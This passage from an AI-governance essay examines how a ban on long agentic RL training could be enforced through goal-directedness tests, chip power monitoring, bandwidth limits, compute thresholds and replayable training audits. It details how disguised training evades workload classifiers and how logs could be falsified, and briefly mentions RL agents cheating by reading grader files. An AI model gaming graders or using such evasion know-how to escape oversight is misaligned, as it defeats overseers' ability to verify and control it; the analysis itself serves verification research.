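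The theory behind this concerns situations the original model has never met. A careful predictor of trustworthy people cannot be certain what they would do there, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take, especially simple ones. "Once something unprecedented happens, do whatever maximises the reward" is a simple instruction. RL can train the agent to follow it for a one-off penalty that depends mainly on the instruction's length, however long the agent then runs. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

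The theorem describes an idealised predictor that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues also say that current systems are too weak to show the whole effect. Their experiment confirmed that switching to a simple behaviour takes few nats, but not that maximising reward is simple. These results still show how an exemption could go wrong. A cap of 0.02 nats per token would allow 10 nats for a 500-token reply and 12,000 nats for the 600,000 tokens of run D. The law would therefore have to cap the total for an episode, and even 10 nats was enough to spoil a short conversation.

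The paper proposes a safer reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible account of how the trusted people behave, and requests human help when those accounts disagree. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such a model at the scale of a modern language model, so the exemption cannot require one.

Light RL also lends itself to redescription. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

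π*(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x) / β ) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing text x, r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising the reward with this penalty is equivalent to approximating that distribution, which has the form of a Bayesian update. A developer could thus truthfully tell a regulator that it was performing Bayesian inference, the very thing Bengio's design is supposed to do. The difference lies in r(x), which in one case records what pleased a customer and in the other how well a claim explains the data. This is why the draft clause does not use the word "reward".

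### Measuring goals in the finished model

A regulator could test the finished model for goals, regardless of how it was trained. This would cover a model that had learned its goals by imitation and exempt one whose preference training had done no harm. Two research groups have proposed formal tests.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If walking towards the cheese took a mouse further away from it, the mouse would learn to walk the other way, while a rock would roll downhill regardless. Under this definition, a system either is an agent or isn't, and somebody has to choose the variables that describe it. The definition might also be too easy to satisfy. An inspector could change what a familiar command does and see whether the model adjusts its plan,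 but a pretrained model in a good scaffold would probably adjust too, because it can read the error message.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best cheese-seeking model predicts its choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it.

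The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. For 300 two-way choices it is about 208, so a legal threshold would have to be different for every task. The score also depends on how difficult the task is. In tests on a small simulated grid with a cliff and a gust of wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for pursuing that target fell even though the agent still played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. An agent that was very good at an easy but harmful task would therefore get a fairly low score.

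The method is also hard to apply to a large language model, because the inspector has to run other strategies in the same environment and the calculation may be intractable at realistic sizes. Two nearly identical models can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations. Scoring a model on the text it writes reveals little, since any system that always does the same thing appears fully directed at doing it. The inspector must instead choose outcomes in the world, such as passing tests or gaining access to an account, and will get a misleadingly low score if they overlook the one the model pursues. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical faults in the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or by looking for goals inside the network.

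MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. Inspectors could therefore find signs of a distant goal in a short test. But the theorem does not work in reverse, because a model that steers towards some state of affairs tomorrow may have no aim beyond it. A one-day test could not distinguish that model from one with plans for the rest of the year.

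## Can chip monitoring detect prohibited training?

If inspectors cannot infer a model's goals from its behaviour, they could instead monitor the chips during training. Chips cannot be copied the way code and data can, and their power draw changes with what they are computing. Workload classification means using measurements such as power draw to infer what kind of computation a chip is running.

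For a ban on long-horizon agentic training, inspectors would need answers to three questions:

- Is the chip training a model at all?
- If so, is the training RL?
- If it is RL, are the episodes long enough to be illegal?

Researchers have tested the first question on real hardware, with good results. None of their experiments included RL, and there appears to be no published study that uses chip measurements to distinguish RL from other training or to infer episode length.

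### Finding the chips

Inspectors can only measure chips they know about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train one model together. Tracking is fairly practical because a few companies dominate the supply chain. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers in known places, since a distant chip cannot answer quickly.

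A register of this kind shows who has the chips, but regulators also need to know what the chips are doing, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

### Is the chip training?

When a model reads or writes a token, the chip does about two arithmetic operations per weight. Training adds about four more to work out how each weight should change, so it takes about three times as much arithmetic and energy as running the model on the same text. The chip then updates the weights, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly drops.

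Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 recordings on nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The recordings covered training, inference (running a finished model) and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model in 98.2% of the recorded windows, most of which were 30 seconds long.

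Rahman and Tajdari then disguised some of the training and retrained the classifier on the results, over five rounds. The classifier caught every run that used a disguise it had been trained on. Its average accuracy was 95.2% on disguises it had not been trained on. For the hardest of these, which they designed with access to an earlier version of the classifier, the detection rate fell to between 43% and 87%. Runs spread over several chips were easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, but no run used more than eight chips, while frontier developers use tens of thousands.

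Even with 98% accuracy, the classifier could produce mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. If 100 of a company's 10,000 chips were secretly training a model, the classifier would flag about 99 of them, along with about 300 that were not. Inspectors could improve on this by combining readings, since a large training run keeps many chips busy for days, but that helps only if the false alarms don't all come from one unusual kind of legal work.

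A company that controls a chip's software could also report false readings. To avoid relying on that software, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor measured the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Of their 1,610 recordings, 680 were of disguised training. On the undisguised recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for unfamiliar language models. It detected at least 99% of the runs for three unfamiliar disguises and between 48% and 88% for a fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

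Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training, whereas Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a monitor to recognize only permitted work. The operator declares a chip's workload, inspectors record the chip's current while it runs that workload, and the monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and declared inference and idling as the permitted work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a day-long test, it also caught all 188 hidden training sessions, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

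An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly during non-AI work, and it flagged a run that discarded every change to the weights. It also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson used recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If any training gets into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with training of their own. The experiment used a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, and a company that serves many models would have far more work to declare.

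A power meter outside the building would be less intrusive. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this pattern even as it speeds up and slows down. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a day of monitoring, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to train the model equally well. The power data were simulated, however, so the method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

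### What the hardware has to guarantee

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the readings are genuine. To stop a company that owns its chips from faking them, the researchers assume three protections that ordinary software cannot provide. The monitor must read values from a part of the chip that the owner cannot alter. The chip must sign each reading with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that nobody can substitute a forged reading or replay an old one. Each time it starts, the chip must also check that it is running the approved monitoring software.

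All of this depends on the owner being unable to open the chip and extract the key. O'Gara and colleagues treat tamper resistance as an open problem, especially when the attacker might be a government. With an external sensor, inspectors don't have to trust the chip, but they have to get into the building to install the sensor, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect they would probably have to stay there.

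### Is the training RL?

In an RL run, some chips generate rollouts, which is the same computation as serving a model to customers. Others use the scored rollouts to update the weights. Generation takes most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about RL on language models.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an unusually large example, in which the company trained its Beam model by RL for four weeks using about 10,500 chips, mostly on agent tasks and reasoning. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated rollouts. A classifier that labeled about 80% to 84% of the chips as doing inference would therefore have been correct, even though they were all part of a training run.

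Monitoring could show that the remaining chips, which update the weights, are being used for training, but probably not that the training is RL. On these chips, RL differs from imitation training mainly in multiplying each token's adjustment by a number based on the reward, which adds negligible computation. Long software RL (run D) and imitation of recorded agent sessions (run E) should therefore look much alike there. The experiments covered various kinds of supervised training and fine-tuning but no RL, so they don't settle whether monitoring could distinguish the two.

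RL may also weaken the test that measures a whole building's power use. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main training run accounts for 90% of the computing load at its peak. In a run like Beam's, at most a fifth of the chips would follow the regular beat, and the rest would produce the irregular pattern of inference. Nobody has tested whether the beat would still be detectable.

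Traffic between the two groups of chips may be a better clue. Reflection AI sent new weights to the generating chips after every update, whereas a commercial service can keep the same weights for weeks. Inspectors monitoring the network could look for these repeated transfers, but developers are making them much smaller. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that a single RL update leaves about 99% of the weights unchanged at the precision used for generation, because most changes are small enough to disappear in rounding. They cut the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to 140 MB by sending only the weights that had changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a similar method with a similar saving.

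Kimpson's approach would work well under a law that forbade all training at a given site, because the monitor would flag a company that had declared only inference as soon as it updated the weights. But a ban on agentic RL would leave other training legal, so the company could truthfully declare imitation training on the same chips. The monitor would then have to tell two kinds of training apart, which it has never been tested on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart on the chip as the two converge.

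### How long are the episodes?

In the simplest form of RL, the chips that update the weights wait until every episode in a batch has finished. Inspectors could then use the gap between updates to estimate roughly how long the longest episode took.

An inspector who timed the weight updates in Reflection AI's training of Beam would learn nothing about the rollouts that lasted more than six hours, because the company kept updating the weights while rollouts were still in progress, and even replaced the weights in the middle of a rollout. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but about 2% of the more than 100 million, or some two million, took more than an hour. For roughly one update in five, at least one of the rollouts had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the long rollouts would have left thousands of expensive chips idle.

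The chips that generate episodes are no more revealing. Each one works on many episodes at once and continues with the others while one waits for a tool. A company's customers may also be using the same model as a coding agent for hours at a time, which would produce a similar mix of work. The length-based clause suggested earlier counts responses from outside the model, and no experiment has shown how to count those from a power reading. The sandboxes that produce the responses are a separate service, and an inspector could get the count from that service's logs.

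### How many operations does RL take?

Inspectors might still hope to recognise a prohibited run by its size. For a model with N active weights that generates T tokens during RL, generation takes about 2NT operations and training on those tokens takes about 6NT:

C ≈ 2NT + 6NT = 8NT.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same two figures. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2NT if the developer compares the rollouts with a fixed reference model, for example to apply a KL penalty.

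Suppose the model from the earlier compute example, with 10¹¹ active weights, generates 10¹¹ tokens during RL, enough for about 167,000 episodes as long as the one in run D. With its pretraining included, the total looks like this:

| Stage | Operations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 99.3% |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| Updating the weights | 6 × 10²² | 0.5% |

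The RL uses 8 × 10²² operations, which is 1/125 of the European threshold of 10²⁵ and 1/1,250 of the 10²⁶ threshold in S. 2938. The model exceeds the European threshold only because of its pretraining. To reach 10²⁵ through RL alone, the model would have to generate 12.5 trillion tokens, or about 21 million episodes like the one in run D.

The answer depends heavily on what inspectors count. If they counted operations, they could conclude that pretraining was the larger part of Reflection AI's Beam project, even though RL used more than twice as many chip-days. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With 100 million rollouts, RL would match that only if the average rollout were nearly 180,000 tokens long. But pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 chip-days, while RL used about 294,000.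 RL used more mainly because a chip performs far fewer operations per second when it is generating. By the formula, generation needs a third as many operations as updating, but in Beam's run it occupied four or five times as many chips.

A developer can also start from somebody else's model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model for legal and news research that its developers built on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. They counted 4.6 × 10²³ operations for their own training, including about 2 × 10²³ for RL, and concluded that the model was well below the European threshold. The count left out the base model's pretraining. It also depends on how hard the chips were working, which is uncertain. For the first stage of RL, the developers estimated this at 35% of the maximum, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, so the true number of operations in that stage could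 vary almost threefold. The second stage of RL used 256 chips for less than six days, so an inspector looking for a run the size of frontier pretraining would not have noticed it.

Legislators could set a separate, much lower limit for RL, such as 10²² operations. This would cover the example, but it would also cover long RL on mathematics (run C), which supporters of the ban want to keep legal. Inspectors would still need to know which chips were running RL.

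### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a registry of what each chip has been doing. Inspectors would verify part of it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then try to show that the chip-hours left unverified were too few for a prohibited run. With this method, inspectors would not need to recognise the prohibited run directly.

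The method works better for large runs than for small ones. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when updating weights, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100. The updates in the example would take about 42,000 chip-hours. Adding 4.5 generating chips for each updating chip, as in Beam's run, brings the total to about 230,000 chip-hours, which the company's chips provide in 2 hours and 20 minutes. To rule out such a run over a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03% of the company's chip-hours, and failed jobs could easily leave more than that unaccounted for. Beam's RL run would be easier to exclude because it took about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the year's total.

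### Slowing the connections between chips

Governments could also make some kinds of training impractical without recognising them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would hinder training across groups because chips that train a large model together have to exchange proposed changes to all its weights, whereas chips that run a finished model only need to receive and send text.

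Scher and Thiergart work this out for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Ordinary training would need each group to send and receive 131 GB a second. Inference would need about 85 KB a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Better methods of training across distant sites might reduce the training figure by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB a second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 KB (1 megabit) a second, which would leave enough for inference but slow such training about a hundredfold. Loading Llama's weights at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow fast transfers at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours.

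Scher and Thiergart warn that the limit might stop working if most of the computing in a training run became inference. RL has moved a long way in that direction. In the example with 10¹¹ weights, a single group of 128 chips could do all the updates in about two weeks. The other groups would send it text, which the limit is meant to allow, and get back the weights that had changed. Sending a full 200 GB copy of the weights would take more than 18 days, but if only 1% of them changed, as Miahi and Belilovsky found, it would take about four and a half hours. The generating chips could then receive new weights about five times a day, so a run of 50 updates, like Amazon's shorter ones, would need ten days for these transfers. Sending the generated text to the updating group would take longer, about 20 days uncompressed. The limit would therefore delay this run by about a week, although it is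 supposed to slow training a hundredfold. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the 1% on models of up to 7 billion weights, so the figure could be different for larger ones.

Controlling when the generating chips receive new weights might work better. A company that serves customers loads new weights only when it releases or corrects a model, so requiring approval for each new version would be a small burden. RL on the same chips could proceed no faster than approvals were granted. The developer could still generate a large batch of rollouts with one set of weights and train on the successful ones afterwards, which would be closer to run E than to run D.

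### When the computing happens after training

Thresholds for training compute assume that a model's ability depends mainly on the computing that went into training it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this assumption is failing, because developers can also improve results by letting a finished model use more computing on each task. It might reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

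10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8,

or nearly 10²⁷ operations. It would be legal under a limit of 10²⁵ and as capable as a model well above 10²⁶. The exchange rate does not hold without limit, since many methods stop helping after a certain amount of inference. Ord expected developers to keep raising that ceiling, and Beam fits the prediction: RL extended the range over which a larger reasoning budget improved its results on software tasks.

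Ord distinguishes extra inference after release from inference that developers use during training. Developers can have a model work on problems at great length, keep the best results and train the next model to produce them directly, then repeat this with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, using a slow search to find better moves and then training the network to predict them. Even a perfect training detector would not detect extra inference after release, because it involves no training. Extra inference during training does end in an update, but the update may look like ordinary imitation, and most of the computing comes before it.

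Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, for models whose developers have trained them to use a lot of inference. Agentic RL would be an obvious case, since it teaches a model to spend hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. Ord objects that the rule would be more complicated and its boundaries less clear. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing thresholds place no obligations on inference, and sees them as a first filter for deciding which models need closer attention. A threshold used that way can be low and crude. If every company that trained or modified a model above 10²⁴ operations, counting the base model, had to open its records, Beam's pretraining alone would put it over the threshold, however few operations its RL had taken.

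## What could auditors establish?

Access to a developer's files makes an inspector's job easier than measuring the chips alone, because the files contain most of what a power meter cannot measure, such as how long the training episodes were and what earned a reward. But the developer wrote the files, decides which to hand over, and regards many as trade secrets.

### What to ask for

Two draft clauses from earlier sections can serve as the legal test. The length clause forbids training a general-purpose model on the results of episodes with more than 30 outside responses, or with at least one response and more than 100,000 written tokens. The signal clause forbids training signals that depend on what happens, or is predicted to happen, after anyone uses a model's output. An inspector would want seven kinds of record to apply both clauses to a single run.

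| Record | What the inspector looks for | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | What the score is computed from | Does the signal depend on what happens after an output is used? |
| Task environments | Tools, network access, files carried over from earlier episodes | Does anything outside the model respond, and do several episodes count as one? |
| Episode limits | The highest number of responses and tokens allowed | Can an episode exceed the length limit? |
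| Update rule | How scores and weightings change the model | Do consequences affect the size of an update, even if they don't affect the score? |
| Checkpoint-selection log | Which versions the developer compared, and why it kept one | Did the developer choose a version for its effects? |
| Data sources | Where the examples came from and which ones the developer discarded | Did it keep AI sessions because they succeeded? |
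| Rollouts | What the model did and what came back | Did the run match the other records? |

Suppose a company declares a programming run with at most 25 responses per episode and a reward for "code quality". The configuration file confirms the limit, but the setup script starts each episode with the folder left by the previous one, and the company ran its episodes in chains of four. Under the length clause, each chain is one episode with up to 100 responses. The reward code also runs the program, which the signal clause forbids, and adds a point if it passes its tests. The declaration mentioned neither fact, but an auditor could easily find both in a few pages of code.

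Gilbert and colleagues proposed a standard form for such declarations in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a Reward Report, developers explain what an RL system optimises and why they chose it, and they update the document as the system changes. This history would help an inspector, since a reward that was once legal may have changed. But the report is the developer's description of the code, so the inspector would have to read the code as well.

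Software can search rollouts, even though they are bulky. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how one developer audited its own RL sessions every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each round. Each session's record held every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. Scripts searched all the sessions for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. The developer also rebuilt the finished work from the three best sessions in each of 147 environments (441 sessions a round) and checked what it actually did. Checking the length clause would be simpler, because a script would only have to count the tool results, follow any links between episodes and add up the tokens.

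### Rerunning parts of a run

None of this proves that the developer trained the model with the code it handed over. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed to check this with training transcripts, records complete enough for someone else to repeat parts of the run. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals, together with the code, the settings and the data in the order it used them.
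2. It gives the inspector a hash of each snapshot. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The developer can keep the snapshot secret but can no longer swap it for another.
3. Afterwards, the inspector chooses some segments, which are the stretches of training between one snapshot and the next.
4. The inspector loads the snapshot at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training from there on a trusted computer.
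5. The inspector compares the result with the developer's next snapshot.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that inspectors would not repeat every training run, because a government would then need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

The comparison in the last step is difficult because running the same training twice rarely produces identical weights. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c), and chips add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) therefore accepted any result within a set distance of the recorded snapshot. A dishonest developer could use that allowance to make a small undeclared change in every segment, so *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires exact agreement.

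Exact agreement on any computer is expensive. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone with a consumer Nvidia card or a Mac can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps, down to the last bit. Training cost about five times as much as usual. Xia and colleagues instead require the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Under that requirement, exactness and record-keeping slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

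Xia and colleagues also tested a complete audit. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of the size of the update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. After sealing the record, they drew ten steps at random. The auditor's program accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the recorded update had size zero but the rerun gave 0.085. The program stopped there, but separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two violations. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. That is long for a sample of ten steps, because checking a step means rerunning everything since the last snapshot.

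### Rerunning reinforcement learning

These trials did not include RL. Shavit lists the share of RL steps in a run among the facts a transcript could establish. But one safeguard is to fix the order of the training data before the run begins, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend it to RL. Without this safeguard, as Choi and colleagues explain, a dishonest developer can construct a batch of data that pushes the weights in any direction it likes. The developer could then train a model illegally and write a transcript of legal training that ends at the same weights. A random seed agreed in advance can settle the order of pretraining data, but in RL the model generates much of its data during the run, so that data can't be ordered beforehand.

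*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) suggests fixing the seeds that govern the model's random choices instead. The model's text then depends only on the weights, the prompt and the seed, so an auditor can regenerate it. The developer would also commit in advance to the reward rule, or to the exact reward model if it uses one. The paper treats RL as an open problem and recommends starting with mathematics and code, where fixed rules determine the score.

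Generating the same text twice is getting easier, for commercial reasons. RL software computes each token's probability once when the model writes it and again when the weights are updated. The two results usually differ slightly because different programs split up the sums differently, and this mismatch can ruin a training run. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a 30-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. With the paper's method, which makes the two computations agree to the last bit, the model kept improving, and steps took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as normal. The method is meant to improve stability, but results that don't depend on how the work is divided among chips should also be easier for an inspector to reproduce. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports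 that a collaboration involving the slime software project has already made RL training fully reproducible.

An auditor can also check rollouts without requiring an exact match. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model by RL, using rollouts from volunteers' untrusted computers. Every 32 tokens, a volunteer's computer stored a fingerprint of the model's internal state. A trusted computer then processed the finished text in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compared its own internal states with the fingerprints, allowing for differences between chips. A second check looked for improbable words, in case a volunteer had used a smaller model to write the text. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. The tasks were mathematics and short programming problems, which are much simpler than the long software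 work with tools in run D.

Run D also has an environment, which may change before the audit. A website the agent visited in June may be gone by October, and reusing the random seed won't restore it. But an inspector can classify the run without recreating the environment. If the developer stored every response from the environment, the inspector can feed those responses to the declared model and check whether it would have produced the recorded actions. If the score came from tests, the inspector can rerun them on the saved files. Given the rollouts and the scores, repeating the weight update is much like repeating ordinary training. The record would have to note which version of the weights produced each token, because some developers replace the weights in the middle of a rollout.

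Auditors would still lack proof that the record of stored responses is accurate. A developer could make 300 responses look like 30 by deleting most of them. The deletions would probably leave traces, such as an agent correcting line 212 of a file it has apparently never opened, and the check for improbable words might detect them. This would be worth testing on real agent sessions.

### How many segments to check

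If a fraction f of the segments breaks the rule and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one of the offending segments is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 2% of segments are in breach, an inspector who checks 150 at random has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one breach. The length of the run hardly matters as long as it has many more than 150 segments. In a run of 10,000 segments, the inspector would check 1.5% of the work. RL runs can be much shorter. Amazon's longer ones had 300 updates. If each update is a segment, 2% is six segments, and the inspector would have to check 117 of the 300 for the same 95% chance.

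Small samples often miss bad steps. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps would find a single bad step 5% of the time. If ten of the steps were bad, the check would find at least one of them 41% of the time.

The chance of finding RL also depends on what the inspector samples from. In the compute example earlier, RL accounted for about 0.7% of all operations, including pretraining. An inspector who sampled the whole project in proportion to computing would need about 427 segments for a 95% chance of including at least one from RL. Sampling each declared stage separately avoids the need for so many segments.

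Xia and colleagues tested an audit that used the developer's own figures to check more of the steps with unusual errors or update sizes. When the violation was a learning rate four times too high, this cut the time for an equally thorough audit by 49% or 67% compared with random sampling, depending on the number of altered steps. When the violation was skipped updates, which did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer. Agentic RL might not look unusual in such figures either, so at least part of the sample should be random. The inspector should draw the sample only after the developer has sealed the record.

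A successful rerun shows only that the record is accurate. A developer who trained run D and recorded it honestly would pass every rerun, but the inspector would catch the violation by reading the reward code. The 95% figure therefore depends on the inspector both rerunning each chosen segment and reading what it contains.

### What if the records are incomplete?

The calculation also assumes that every segment is on the list. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an RL log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Even with exact replay, this does not establish that the program writing the log accurately recorded what happened during training. A developer could also keep a perfect log of one run while leaving another run out entirely.

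For a model that customers use, inspectors can follow the chain of snapshots in its transcript. The hash of the released weights must match that of the last snapshot, and the first snapshot must be either a random starting point or a model with its own transcript, as Jia and colleagues require. The easiest way to hide undeclared training on that model is then to falsify a single link. The developer takes one snapshot, secretly trains the model as an agent, and presents the result as the next snapshot. If one of 10,000 links is false, checking 150 at random has a 1.5% chance of finding it.

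Inspectors would need a test that takes little compute and covers every link, because random sampling is the wrong tool for this. One option is to rerun the links where the weights changed most, as Jia and colleagues do. A developer could make each change smaller by spreading the secret training over many links, but random sampling would then work better because more links would be false. Choi and colleagues use a different test. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on, so inspectors can check whether each snapshot shows this effect for the data it supposedly came from. These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the compute used in the original run, but Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests would stop every form of cheating. The experiments used GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which had no RL stage, so it is unclear how well the tests would reveal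 a hidden one.

None of this helps with a model that has no transcript, such as an internal research model like the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face breach. Shavit proposes having chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer must then produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and a snapshot without one reveals a training run the developer didn't report. This requires trustworthy firmware on nearly every large cluster, much like the chip monitoring described earlier.

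Third parties' records may be easier to get. For example, the service that supplies an agent's sandboxes keeps its own logs and often bills the developer. If a developer declared rollouts for 100 runs and the service had created sandboxes for 122, inspectors would ask about the other 22. There could be an innocent explanation for some of the difference, since developers also use sandboxes to score work and test finished models.

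An inspector could also look for hints in the finished model about which tasks it was trained on. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes inferring whether a developer used particular prompts in RL by comparing the probabilities that the released model and a reference version give to each token. An inspector could try this on tasks the developer denies having used. The traces are weak for tasks the model could already do before RL, because training on them hardly changed it. The inspector also has to guess which tasks to try.

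### Twenty-eight ways to check

Testimony from people who worked on a hidden training run may be better evidence than any file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to verify limits on AI research. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five target the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher, who works at MIRI, ranked the mechanisms informally by cost and benefit and did not test them. Scher does not specify which research would be illegal, so the paper's judgements apply only loosely to a ban on one training method.

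For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. The paper models its rewards for informants on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones, and would allow the researcher's own government to watch over the interview. Scher also lists polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

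This kind of evidence seems fairly likely to reveal agentic training, because people have to build the environments, keep the sandboxes running and deal with agents that cheat. This may change. Scher notes that AI companies are automating their own research, and once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project will still need chips but few people who might talk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and none of the 28 mechanisms solves it.

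For declared companies, Scher favours automated methods, especially AI systems that read the company's code and report only what bears on compliance. These methods suit a ban on a training method unusually well, because episode limits and reward functions are ordinary code. Inspectors would have to make sure the review covered all the code that actually ran and nobody could trick the reviewing model. Scher also rates highly a rule requiring anyone who trains on a large monitored cluster to submit the code for review. A covert group might develop a method on a few hidden chips, but it would want the large cluster for the final run.

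Scher gives less weight to signed statements, in which five or more employees from different divisions declare that the company is doing no forbidden research. These statements cost little but would not stop a highly competent adversary. They could still help a prosecutor prove knowledge, because an engineer who had signed one would find it hard to claim they had never thought about what kind of training the company was running.

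### Auditors and trade secrets

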